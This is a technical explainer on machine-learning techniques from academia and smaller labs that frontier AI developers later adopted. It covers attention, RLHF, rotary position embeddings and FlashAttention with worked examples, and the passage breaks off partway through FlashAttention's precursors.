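# Techniques from academia and smaller labs later adopted by frontier AI developers

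## Background: how language models are built and what counts as adoption from outside

A large language model is a program that predicts text. The companies with the strongest models build them partly from techniques that others published. Six such techniques have spread widely since 2021: rotary position embeddings, FlashAttention, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), direct preference optimization (DPO), multi-head latent attention and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A leading lab that uses one of them may have learned it from outside, or may have already had the idea and not published it.

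Open research directly improves the strongest models unless the leading labs already have most of the useful ideas, in which case an outsider's paper mainly helps their competitors. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research guessed that the labs have little "secret sauce", partly because open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) are not far behind closed ones. But he also gave a counterexample. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing computing power between a model's size and its training data, before DeepMind published them.

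### Tokens and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The English-to-German translation model in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. That paper, written mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

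In the attention step, the layer multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token so far, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score marks a token as relevant. The layer turns the scores into weights and adds up the values in those proportions:

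$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because long vectors produce large ones, which they suspected leave softmax with almost no gradient for training.

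In a made-up example with the tokens "the", "cat" and "sat", the query for "sat" is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the keys are (0, 1, 0, 0) for "the", (1, 0, 1, 1) for "cat" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "sat". The dot products are 0, 4 and 2. Each key has four entries, so these are divided by $\sqrt{4}=2$ to give 0, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The output for "sat" therefore combines about two-thirds of the value vector for "cat" with smaller amounts of the other two, which passes information about the subject to the verb.

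Real models run many of these calculations in parallel, in units called heads. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 entries. The formula doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens, so a model needs another way to represent position. Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector before the first layer. Rotary position embeddings are a later solution to the same problem.

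### The KV cache, and why memory is scarce

When the model moves on to a fourth token, it needs the keys and values of "the", "cat" and "sat" again. They have not changed, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. This saves a great deal of repeated arithmetic and uses a great deal of memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

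$$2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times D \times S \times b$$

where L is the number of layers, $H_{kv}$ the number of heads with their own keys and values, D the length of each vector, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values take up separate space. A model built like Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 such heads and vectors of 128 entries, at two bytes a number. That comes to 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a single request of 128,000 tokens. One of Nvidia's H100 chips has about 80 GB of memory in all, and the model's own parameters have to go somewhere too.

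A large cache takes up memory and also slows generation, because the chip must read the cache, along with the parameters, every time it generates a token. According to *VeriCache* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 takes about 5 milliseconds to generate a token when the context is 5,000 tokens long and about 25 milliseconds when it is 500,000. The amount of data explains nearly all of the difference, since the parameters take up 16 GB in both cases while the cache grows from 0.6 GB to 60 GB.

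Chips can do calculations much faster than they can load data from memory. *All About Rooflines*, a 2025 chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the H100 chip's speed as about 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second and its main memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To run at full speed, the chip therefore has to do roughly 300 operations for every byte it loads. A dot product of two long vectors needs only about half an operation per byte, so a chip doing mostly dot products spends most of its time waiting for data.

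When a model first reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together and reuse each parameter it loads many times, so the limit is usually the speed of calculation. The number of attention scores also grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt twice as long needs four times as many. When the model generates text, it produces one token at a time, and the limit is usually memory. A technique that cuts the bytes a chip has to store or move can therefore be valuable even if it doesn't make the model more capable. FlashAttention and multi-head latent attention both do this.

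### Pre-training, post-training and RLHF

Developers train a model in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The pre-trained model can continue a document but often will not answer a question. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences or automatically checked rewards. Post-training used to take a small share of the compute, and sometimes still does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 model at 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million for pre-training its base model. Lambert expects post-training's share to keep growing.

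The standard early method of post-training was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out OpenAI's version, which produced the InstructGPT models. First, about 40 contractors helped to write example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. For a prompt x with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the training loss is

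$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where r is the score and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model is in effect predicting an 88% chance that people will prefer it. Training pushes that probability up for the choices that the contractors really made.

Finally, the model writes answers of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to score well. A model that chases the score alone tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the model trained on example answers. Leaving out an optional term for pre-training text, the quantity to maximize is the average of

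$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this method to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The algorithm that did the adjusting was proximal policy optimization (PPO), also from OpenAI. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to stop any single update from changing a model too much. PPO compares the new probability of each action (for a language model, each token) with the old one, as a ratio $\rho$, and multiplies it by the advantage A, a measure of how much better the result was than expected:

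$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

When ε is 0.2, making a good token more than 20% more likely in one round of updates brings no further gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, this version averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for a version with no limit on the updates.

Calculating the advantage requires an estimate of the expected reward, which usually comes from another network, the value function. RLHF with PPO therefore uses four networks: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. When the model is large, these take up a lot of memory, and having so many parts makes training harder to keep stable. DPO and GRPO each remove at least one of the four.

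### Who counts as a leading lab, and who as an outsider

A leading lab, or frontier developer, is one whose best models were at or near the top in capability at the date under discussion. In December 2026 the leading labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Anthropic did not exist before 2021. An inflow is a technique that one of the leading labs used after it was published by someone who was not ahead of them. "Ahead" refers to a developer's models as a whole, since anyone who publishes a useful new idea may well be ahead on that idea.

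A university group easily meets the condition. Eastwood reports in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* that industry has more computing power and data than academia, and that in 2021 the average industry model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. Zhuiyi Technology, the small Shenzhen company where rotary position embeddings originated, was in much the same position, as was EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained open models on donated computing time. EleutherAI's largest model in 2021, a year after GPT-3 came out, had 6 billion parameters.

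Microsoft, where LoRA originated in 2021, is harder to classify. It had enormous computing resources, but the strongest language model it could use was GPT-3, which it licensed from OpenAI. It counts as an outsider because its own models were not in the lead. However, it had close commercial ties to OpenAI, and the two companies could have exchanged ideas without publishing them.

DeepSeek is the hardest developer to classify. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok judged its V3 and R1 models to be on par with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which puts DeepSeek close to the top. But V3 came out in the last days of 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months after the OpenAI models they matched. DeepSeek had published both multi-head latent attention and GRPO by the middle of 2024, when it was a strong follower of the leading developers.

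### Four possible findings

Once a leading lab turns out to use an outsider's technique, there are four things one might conclude about what it knew beforehand:

1. The lab lacked the idea.
2. The lab had a near-equivalent, meaning a different method that did much the same job.
3. The lab already used the technique before the outsider published it.
4. The public record is too thin to tell.

The first finding is the hardest to establish. The best evidence would be a lab's own account of using an older method at the time, followed by a documented switch. For preference training, Ouyang and colleagues provide the account of the older method, since their paper shows OpenAI using PPO with a reward model in 2022. It cannot show that nobody at OpenAI had tried something simpler and dropped it. The second and third findings both count as prior use, and either can be mistaken for adoption from outside.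 If a university group had been the first to publish the Chinchilla scaling laws, OpenAI's later use of them would have looked like a lesson from academia, although people at the company already knew them.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The strongest evidence of adoption is a developer's own paper or model card (the document that describes a model at its release), such as OpenAI's card for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Released weights and code are the next strongest, followed by product documentation. Only these three kinds of evidence can support a claim of documented adoption. Staff statements and, below them, press reports can at most make adoption likely, and rumour is the weakest evidence.

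Released weights and code are strong evidence of adoption, but only for some techniques. They show how a model handles position or stores its keys and values, but not whether the developer trained it with DPO or GRPO, or computed attention with FlashAttention, which leaves the architecture unchanged. Product documentation is also limited as evidence, because a company that offers customers a fine-tuning method has adopted it as a product but may never have used it on its own flagship model.

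Staff statements can cover events that no document records, but memory for dates is unreliable, and the choice between the first finding and the third depends on dates. Second-hand accounts are even weaker evidence. For example, Buck Shlegeris writes of hearing that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about its work on reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning. That may be true, but it is one person's report of what others said.

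The best kinds of evidence have become scarce for the leading labs' main models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer fine-tuned with RLHF, but omits further details of its architecture, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the longer decline in disclosure, from a full research paper on GPT-3 to scattered system cards, launch posts and model pages for the GPT-5 series. Across the industry, the average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. Some of that drop may come from new indicators and newly included companies, so it is a rough guide to how much any one lab changed.

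A lab that publishes nothing about its attention layers may use an outsider's design, a better one of its own, or the original 2017 design. The lack of publication doesn't favor any of these, so without other evidence the finding has to be that adoption is unknown.

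## Rotary position embeddings

Attention by itself ignores the order of earlier tokens, because swapping two of them also swaps their scores and values, which leaves the weighted sum unchanged. It therefore can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) solve this by rotating each query and key through an angle proportional to its token's position. The effect of position on the score then depends only on how far apart the two tokens are.

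### What developers used in 2020

In the original transformer's pattern of sines and cosines, entries 2t and 2t+1 for position m are

$$\sin\left(\frac{m}{10000^{2t/d}}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\left(\frac{m}{10000^{2t/d}}\right)$$

where d is the length of the vector. The first entries change quickly from one position to the next and the last ones very slowly.

OpenAI's GPT-3 used learned absolute embeddings instead. The model has a table with one trainable vector for each position, up to the longest text it accepts, and adds the matching vector to each token's embedding. This is easy to build, but the table has no vectors for positions beyond that length. The model also has to learn separately that positions 5 and 6 are neighbours and that positions 805 and 806 are. EleutherAI also objected that developers usually pack short texts together and cut long ones up to fill the training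 window, so a token's absolute position often means little.

Google researchers had been working on relative schemes since 2018. The company's T5 model, from 2019, had a simple one, which adds a learned number b to each score according to the distance between the two tokens:

$$q_m\cdot k_n+b_{m-n}$$

This gives the model the distance between tokens directly. However, the software must add the numbers to a full table of attention scores, and some alternatives to standard attention, such as linear attention, save time by never building that table.

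Jianlin Su, a researcher at Zhuiyi Technology, wanted a method with the advantages of both approaches. It would change each query and key using only its own position, but position would affect their dot product only through the distance between them.

### How the rotation works

The first two entries of a query define a point on a plane, which can be written as the complex number $q=q_1+iq_2$. The first two entries of a key similarly give $k=k_1+ik_2$. The dot product of the two pairs, $q_1k_1+q_2k_2$, equals the real part of $qk^*$, where $k^*$ is $k$ with the sign of its imaginary part flipped.

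Multiplying a complex number by $e^{i\alpha}$ rotates it through the angle α and leaves its length alone. RoPE multiplies a query at position m by $e^{im\theta}$ and a key at position n by $e^{in\theta}$, where θ is a fixed frequency. Flipping the sign in the key turns its rotation backwards, so the two rotations partly cancel:

$$\mathrm{Re}\left[(q\,e^{im\theta})(k\,e^{in\theta})^*\right]=\mathrm{Re}\left[qk^*e^{i(m-n)\theta}\right]$$

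The positions m and n now appear only as a difference.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and the query and key are both (1, 0), a vector of length 1. At position 3, the query turns through 1.5 radians and becomes about (0.07, 1.00). At position 1, the key turns through 0.5 radians and becomes about (0.88, 0.48). Their dot product is cos 1.0, or about 0.54. If the same tokens are at positions 103 and 101, the angles are 51.5 and 50.5 radians. These still differ by 1.0 radian, so the dot product is the same.

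In a March 2021 blog post, titled in English translation *2. Rotary Position Embedding with Diverse Strengths*, Su derived the rotation from the requirements that the dot product depend only on the two vectors and the distance between their positions, and that position 0 leave a vector unchanged. Setting the two positions equal shows that the vectors can keep the same length at every position. Comparing adjacent positions shows that the angle must grow by the same amount at each step, and the simplest solution is rotation at a constant rate.

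A real query has many entries, so RoPE splits it into pairs and gives each pair its own frequency:

$$\theta_i=10000^{-2i/d},\qquad i=0,1,\dots,\tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

In a head with 128 entries, the first pair turns 1 radian per token and completes a rotation about every 6 tokens, while the last pair takes about 54,000 tokens. The fast pairs help distinguish nearby tokens, and the slow pairs help distinguish tokens that are far apart. Su took these frequencies from the original transformer. He also tried letting the model learn them, but they hardly changed, so he kept them fixed. RoPE therefore adds no parameters, but it runs in every layer, whereas the older absolute schemes run once, before the first layer.

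Su also showed that, with these frequencies, an upper bound on the size of the dot product tends to shrink as distance grows. That suits language, where recent tokens usually matter most, but the dot products in a trained model don't have to follow the bound closely. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that some heads rely on the slow pairs, which distance affects little, and others on the fast pairs, which strongly favour recent tokens.

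### From a Chinese blog to Google and Meta

Su had sketched the idea in a 2021 post before the full derivation appeared that March. Zhuiyi released a Chinese model called RoFormer along with the March post. On a Chinese test with long legal documents, RoFormer scored 68.3% when the developers cut the texts at 512 tokens, against 68.1% for a similar model with absolute positions. With a 1,024-token limit, RoFormer reached 69.8%.

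*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) followed in April and reported modest results in English. In translation from English to German, RoPE raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.3 to 27.5. RoFormer learned faster than Google's BERT model in pre-training, but it beat BERT on only three of six language tasks and lost on the other three. These small experiments gave a large lab little reason to change its models.

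EleutherAI supplied better evidence the same month. Stella Biderman, Sid Black and six colleagues wrote an English explanation, *Rotary Embeddings*, to bring the method to people outside the Chinese research circles that had already taken an interest. They pointed out that researchers had published a great many improvements to the transformer and that very few worked well across different code and tasks. So they tried this one in their own code, against the schemes from GPT-3 and T5:

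| Position scheme | Loss, smaller model | Loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute (GPT-3) | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| Relative bias (T5) | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The post gives the size of the smaller models as 125 million parameters in one place and 150 million in another, and the size of the larger ones as 1.4 or 1.5 billion. The smaller models were trained on about 30 billion tokens of web text, and the larger ones on about 8 billion tokens of the Pile, EleutherAI's own dataset.

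EleutherAI estimated that the larger model converged about 30% faster with RoPE than with learned embeddings and 10–20% faster than with T5's bias, measured in training steps. The rotation added 1–3% to the running time once the software combined its operations efficiently. The post gives a single loss for each scheme, with no repeated runs, and 8 billion tokens is a short run for a model of that size. But the schemes ranked in the same order in two codebases and on two datasets, which is more evidence than most proposed changes had.

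EleutherAI then used RoPE in its own models, GPT-J in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) say they replaced GPT-3's learned position embeddings with RoPE because it had worked well in earlier models. As in GPT-J, they rotated only part of each vector. They chose the first 25% of the entries because their early tests suggested that this struck the best balance between performance and computational efficiency.

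In April 2022, a year after a little-known company in Shenzhen published RoPE, Google described PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that used the method and was one of the largest language models in the world. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) cites Google's PaLM paper for the model's use of RoPE, and *GLM-130B* (2022), on a Chinese open model, cites the same paper as a reference for RoPE itself.

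Meta followed in February 2023, using rotary embeddings in LLaMA. Its earlier OPT model had absolute embeddings, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025). In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) list their main changes to the original transformer and name the model that inspired each one. They credit PaLM for the activation function in the feed-forward network and "GPTNeo", EleutherAI's line of models, for rotary embeddings. Developers rarely document their sources this clearly. LLaMA's weights spread widely, and many later open models copied its design.

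### Stretching the context window

A RoPE model's predictions get much worse soon after the text passes the length it trained on, even though the scores depend only on distance. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) suggest in *YaRN* that the slow pairs cause this. In a model with 128-entry heads and a training window of 2,048 tokens, 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a full rotation during training. When the text runs past token 2,048, those pairs turn to angles that did not occur in training.

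The remedies all change the angles and then, usually, train the model a little more. The simplest is position interpolation, proposed independently in 2023 by a blogger called kaiokendev and by Chen and colleagues at Meta. It divides every position by s, the ratio of the new window to the old. Extending the window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 makes s equal to 4, so the model treats token 8,000 as if it were at position 2,000. This keeps all the angles within the range used in training. However, neighbouring tokens are then a quarter of a step apart, so the fast pairs distinguish them less clearly. Peng and colleagues report that models extended this way began to degrade when s exceeded about 8, even after more training.

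Another method raises the base b, which is the 10,000 in the formula for the frequencies. A Reddit post proposed the rule

$$b'=b\cdot s^{d/(d-2)}$$

With 128 entries and s equal to 4, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. The fastest pair still turns 1 radian per token, the slowest turns at exactly a quarter of its original speed, and the others slow down by factors between 1 and 4. EleutherAI explains in a later post that this works better than interpolation without further training, but worse with it. Meta used the same idea in Code Llama, with a base of 1 million.

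YaRN deals with each pair according to r, the number of full circles it makes within the original window. For Llama models, a pair that makes fewer than 1 gets the full slowdown, and a pair that makes more than 32 stays as it was. The pairs in between get a mixture:

$$\theta'=(1-\gamma)\frac{\theta}{s}+\gamma\theta$$

where γ rises steadily from 0 when r is 1 to 1 when r is 32. YaRN also multiplies queries and keys by $0.1\ln s+1$. When s is 16 that is about 1.28 for each, so the scores grow by about 63% and the attention weights become more concentrated. Peng and colleagues found that this improved predictions fairly evenly across a long text.

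YaRN extended the context window of Llama 2 models from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000 with 400 steps of further training. After another 200 steps with the scale factor s increased to 32, the models could handle 128,000 tokens, although the training texts were half that long. The training used less than about 0.1% of the original pre-training data, and a tenth of the tokens that earlier methods needed.

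Researchers outside the frontier labs did most of this work. The YaRN team came from Nous Research (a small company that trains open models), EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. They had posted earlier versions on Reddit and as a proposed code change on GitHub. Alibaba's Qwen 7B used a variant that adjusts the scale factor s as the text gets longer.

### Models that do without it

By 2026 some of the strongest open-weight models had dropped RoPE from some or all of their layers. One reason is that RoPE is hard to rescale for longer contexts. Another is that it interferes with the compressed keys that DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

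Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 without any position encoding. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026), Raschka calls it the first frontier-level model he knows of to do this. K3 has a context window of a million tokens, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a developer who extends it further has no angles to rescale. Moonshot concedes in its launch post on the Kimi website that K3 trails the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

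Removing position information from an ordinary transformer usually worsens its performance. *EfficientLLM* (2025) reports a perplexity of 8.75 for a model without it, against 8.18 for one with learned absolute embeddings. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Raschka explains that the damage is limited because each token can attend only to earlier tokens, which gives the model some information about order. He also notes that a 2023 paper found that models without position encoding performed better on texts longer than those in training, but its models had only about 100 million parameters.

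Kimi K3 and similar models get position information from other layers. Many designs now mix global attention layers, which can attend to the whole text, with local layers, which attend mainly to recent tokens. Dawes and colleagues studied how the local layers can supply position information to the global ones. If a layer simply averages the last 64 tokens, its outputs for two neighbouring tokens share 63 of 64 terms and are very similar. This similarity shrinks with distance and disappears at 64 tokens apart, so a later global layer can use it as a rough measure of distance. This works much less well if every layer attends to the whole text, because around token 1,000 the averages for two tokens ten apart share 99% of their terms. Dawes and colleagues found the pattern they expected in trained models of 120 million and 350 million parameters, and it grew stronger during training. These models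 are tiny by current standards, but K3 suggests that the approach also works at scale.

Such mixed models often use RoPE in their local layers. Other designs use it in the global layers but rotate only some of the pairs, much as GPT-J did in 2021. Thinking Machines' Inkling (2026), a model with 975 billion parameters and a context of about a million tokens, instead uses a learned relative bias, from the same family of methods as T5's. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) still describes RoPE as the usual method.

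### What Google and OpenAI had before

Google had a near-equivalent well before Su's post. T5 used relative positions in 2019, and Google was still describing such schemes shortly before PaLM. *GLaM* (December 2021) reports a relative bias in each layer, and *LaMDA* (January 2022) reports relative attention "as described in T5". Google may have settled both designs before RoPE appeared, since papers often come out long after the decisions they describe, but the two papers still show that it used an older method before changing to Su's version. Because Google already had T5's bias, EleutherAI's estimate of 10–20% faster convergence is a better guide to the value of the change than the 30% figure, which applies to a developer still using learned absolute embeddings.

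OpenAI used learned position embeddings in GPT-3 in 2020 but had moved to relative attention by July 2022. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) trained eight models at OpenAI with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Relative attention was their only change to the GPT-3 architecture, and they reported that it improved performance with a negligible number of extra parameters. They cited Google's work from 2018 and a 2019 paper on a model called Transformer-XL. Their description of the architecture doesn't mention RoPE, which had been public for over a year. These were research models, so they don't show which method GPT-4 used, and OpenAI has never said. OpenAI did use RoPE in its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025.

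No public document shows Google or OpenAI rotating queries and keys before March 2021. Someone at one of them may have tried it, since Su and colleagues cited two recent papers with similar approaches. But if either company had already come to prefer the method, its researchers probably wouldn't have kept building and describing models with older ones. The evidence therefore suggests that Google adopted the method from outside, replacing a near-equivalent with something somewhat better. OpenAI also had a near-equivalent by 2022 and is on record as using RoPE in 2025, but it is not known when it first switched.

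## FlashAttention

FlashAttention computes attention with the same result as the standard formula but moves much less data in and out of a chip's main memory. It leaves the model's design unchanged, so a developer can adopt it by replacing one piece of software. Dao, Fu and colleagues at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo introduced it in *FlashAttention*, first released in May 2022.

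### The cost of moving the score matrix

A graphics processor (GPU) has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to its arithmetic circuits. Nvidia's A100, the main chip in the 2022 experiments, has 40 to 80 GB of main memory, which transfers 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second. The smaller memory is about ten times as fast but holds only about 20 MB in total, with 192 KB in each of the chip's 108 processing units.

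Attention needs a score for every query with every key. A text of 8,192 tokens has about 67 million scores per head, and at two bytes per score they take up about 134 MB. That is far too much for the fast memory, so a standard program works in three steps:

1. It multiplies the queries by the keys and writes the scores to main memory.
2. It reads the scores back, applies softmax and writes the weights to main memory.
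3. It reads the weights back, multiplies them by the values and writes the output.

A 134 MB matrix therefore crosses between the two memories four times, for a total of about 537 MB per head. Moving this much data takes about 0.27 milliseconds at 2 trillion bytes per second. If each key has 128 entries, the multiplications need only about 0.11 milliseconds at the A100's top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so the chip spends more time moving data than calculating. The queries, keys, values and outputs total only about 8 MB, so almost all the traffic comes from intermediate results.

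By 2022 researchers had published many approximate methods, such as Linformer and Performer, which avoid computing the full attention matrix. Dao and colleagues pointed out that many of these methods reduced the arithmetic without running faster, because their designers had ignored the time spent on memory access. Few developers adopted them. According to *The Evolution of FlashAttention*, a post on the ICLR conference blog, large models still rely on exact attention.

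### How the algorithm works

FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the fast memory, a technique called tiling. It loads one block of keys and values, then goes through the blocks of queries in turn. For each pair of blocks, it computes the scores, takes their exponentials, multiplies these by the values and adds the result to a running output. It does all this in a single kernel (a program that carries out one operation on a GPU), so it never has to write the scores to main memory.

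Softmax makes it difficult to compute attention one block at a time, because it divides by a sum over all the scores for a query, including those in blocks the program hasn't reached yet. Programs also subtract the largest score, which might be in the last block, from every score before taking exponentials, because the exponential of 89 or more is too large for the usual number formats.

FlashAttention therefore keeps two running numbers for each query: the largest score so far, m, and the sum of exponentials so far, ℓ. When a new block has largest score $\tilde m$ and sum $\tilde\ell$, the program updates them:

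$$m'=\max(m,\tilde m),\qquad \ell'=e^{m-m'}\,\ell+e^{\tilde m-m'}\,\tilde\ell$$

Suppose a query's scores are 1 and 3 in the first block and 2 and 5 in the second. After the first block, the largest score is 3 and the sum is $e^{1-3}+e^{3-3}$, or about 1.135. The second block raises the largest score to 5. The program had subtracted 3 from the earlier scores and should now have subtracted 5, so it multiplies the old sum by $e^{3-5}$ before adding the new terms:

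$$1.135\times e^{3-5}+e^{2-5}+e^{5-5}\approx 1.203$$

Computing the sum directly from all four scores gives the same answer:

$$e^{1-5}+e^{3-5}+e^{2-5}+e^{5-5}\approx 0.018+0.135+0.050+1=1.203$$

The running output needs the same correction. If the four values were the numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, the first block would contribute 0.135 × 10 + 1 × 20, or about 21.35. Multiplying by $e^{3-5}$ reduces this to 2.89, and the second block brings the total to 44.38. Dividing by 1.203 gives 36.9, the same result as ordinary attention.

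During training, the software runs the model forward to get a prediction, then works backward to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass uses the attention weights again, so standard programs store the whole matrix. FlashAttention stores only the output and the numbers needed to normalize each query's weights, then recomputes the weights block by block in fast memory. The extra memory it uses grows in proportion to the length of the text, while standard attention's grows with the square of the length.

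Recomputing adds arithmetic but saves time. In a test on an A100 with texts of 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention used 75.2 billion operations for the forward and backward passes, against 66.6 billion for standard attention. But it moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 35.3 GB, and finished in 11.7 milliseconds instead of 35.1. These figures come from the published conference paper, while the June 2022 version of *FlashAttention* reported a larger gain, from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3.

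### Memory traffic and measured speed

Let N be the number of tokens, d the number of entries in a key and M the number of values that fit in fast memory. Leaving out constant factors, standard attention reads and writes $Nd+N^2$ numbers in main memory, and FlashAttention

$$\frac{N^2d^2}{M}$$

A block of keys can hold about M/d tokens, so the text is split into about Nd/M blocks. For each block, the program goes through all the queries and outputs, which contain about Nd numbers. Multiplying Nd/M by Nd gives the formula, N²d²/M.

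Dao and colleagues take M to be about 100 KB, enough for about 50,000 two-byte numbers. With 64 entries per key, $d^2/M$ is then about 1/12, and with 128 entries it is about 1/3. These ratios are rough guides because the formula omits constants, but they fit the measurements. With 64 entries, FlashAttention ran 2 to 4 times as fast as the standard version in PyTorch, the most widely used software library for building neural networks, and the gain was generally smaller with 128. The formula still contains $N^2$. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that both the arithmetic and the memory traffic remain quadratic in the length of the text, with a much smaller constant for the traffic.

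Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can beat this formula by more than a constant factor at every size of fast memory. They proved this by considering a fast memory large enough to hold all the inputs, where the formula comes to Nd, the amount of memory access needed just to read the inputs once. The result is fairly weak because it doesn't by itself rule out a better method at the memory sizes of real chips.

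The gains in full training runs depended heavily on the baseline. All of these runs used eight A100s:

| Model | Baseline software | Baseline time | Time with FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Nvidia's record-setting code | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| GPT-2 small | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 small | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |
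| GPT-2 medium | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days |

FlashAttention was more than three times as fast as Hugging Face's general-purpose code. It was only 15% faster than Nvidia's BERT code, which held the speed record in MLPerf 1.1, an industry benchmark, partly because BERT's texts were just 512 tokens long. A leading lab with its own GPU engineers probably had code closer in speed to Nvidia's than to Hugging Face's, so the larger speedup overstates what the lab stood to gain on short texts.

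GPT-2 small with a context of 4,096 tokens trained in 3.6 days using FlashAttention, which was still faster than training it with a context of 1,024 tokens using Megatron-LM. The longer context lowered the model's perplexity from 18.2 to 17.5.

### Precursors at Nvidia and Google

Dao and colleagues described tiling and recomputation as established techniques, and all the main parts of FlashAttention had appeared before in some form. Two of the closest precursors came from Nvidia and one from Google.

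Nvidia's Milakov and Gimelshein (2018) introduced the running softmax in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*. They wanted to speed up the last step of a language model, where softmax turns scores for the whole vocabulary into probabilities. The usual numerically safe method read each score three times and wrote one result. Keeping a running maximum and a running sum removed one of the reads and made softmax up to 1.3 times as fast on Nvidia's V100 chip. They didn't apply the method to attention, and their program still had to fetch the scores from main memory. They suggested merging softmax with the layer before it to avoid this, but warned that it would be harder. FlashAttention merges these steps for attention, along with the multiplication by the values that comes after softmax. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) credits Milakov and Gimelshein with the running softmax and Google's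 Rabe and Staats with its use in attention.

*Self-attention Does Not Need $O(n^2)$ Memory* (Rabe and Staats, December 2021) came closest to the full algorithm. It described a method that processes keys and values in chunks, tracks the largest score, and recomputes intermediate results in the backward pass. At 16,384 tokens, the method cut the extra memory for a forward pass from 1 GB to 17 MB, but it was about 13% slower than standard attention in the forward pass and about 35% slower when it also computed gradients.

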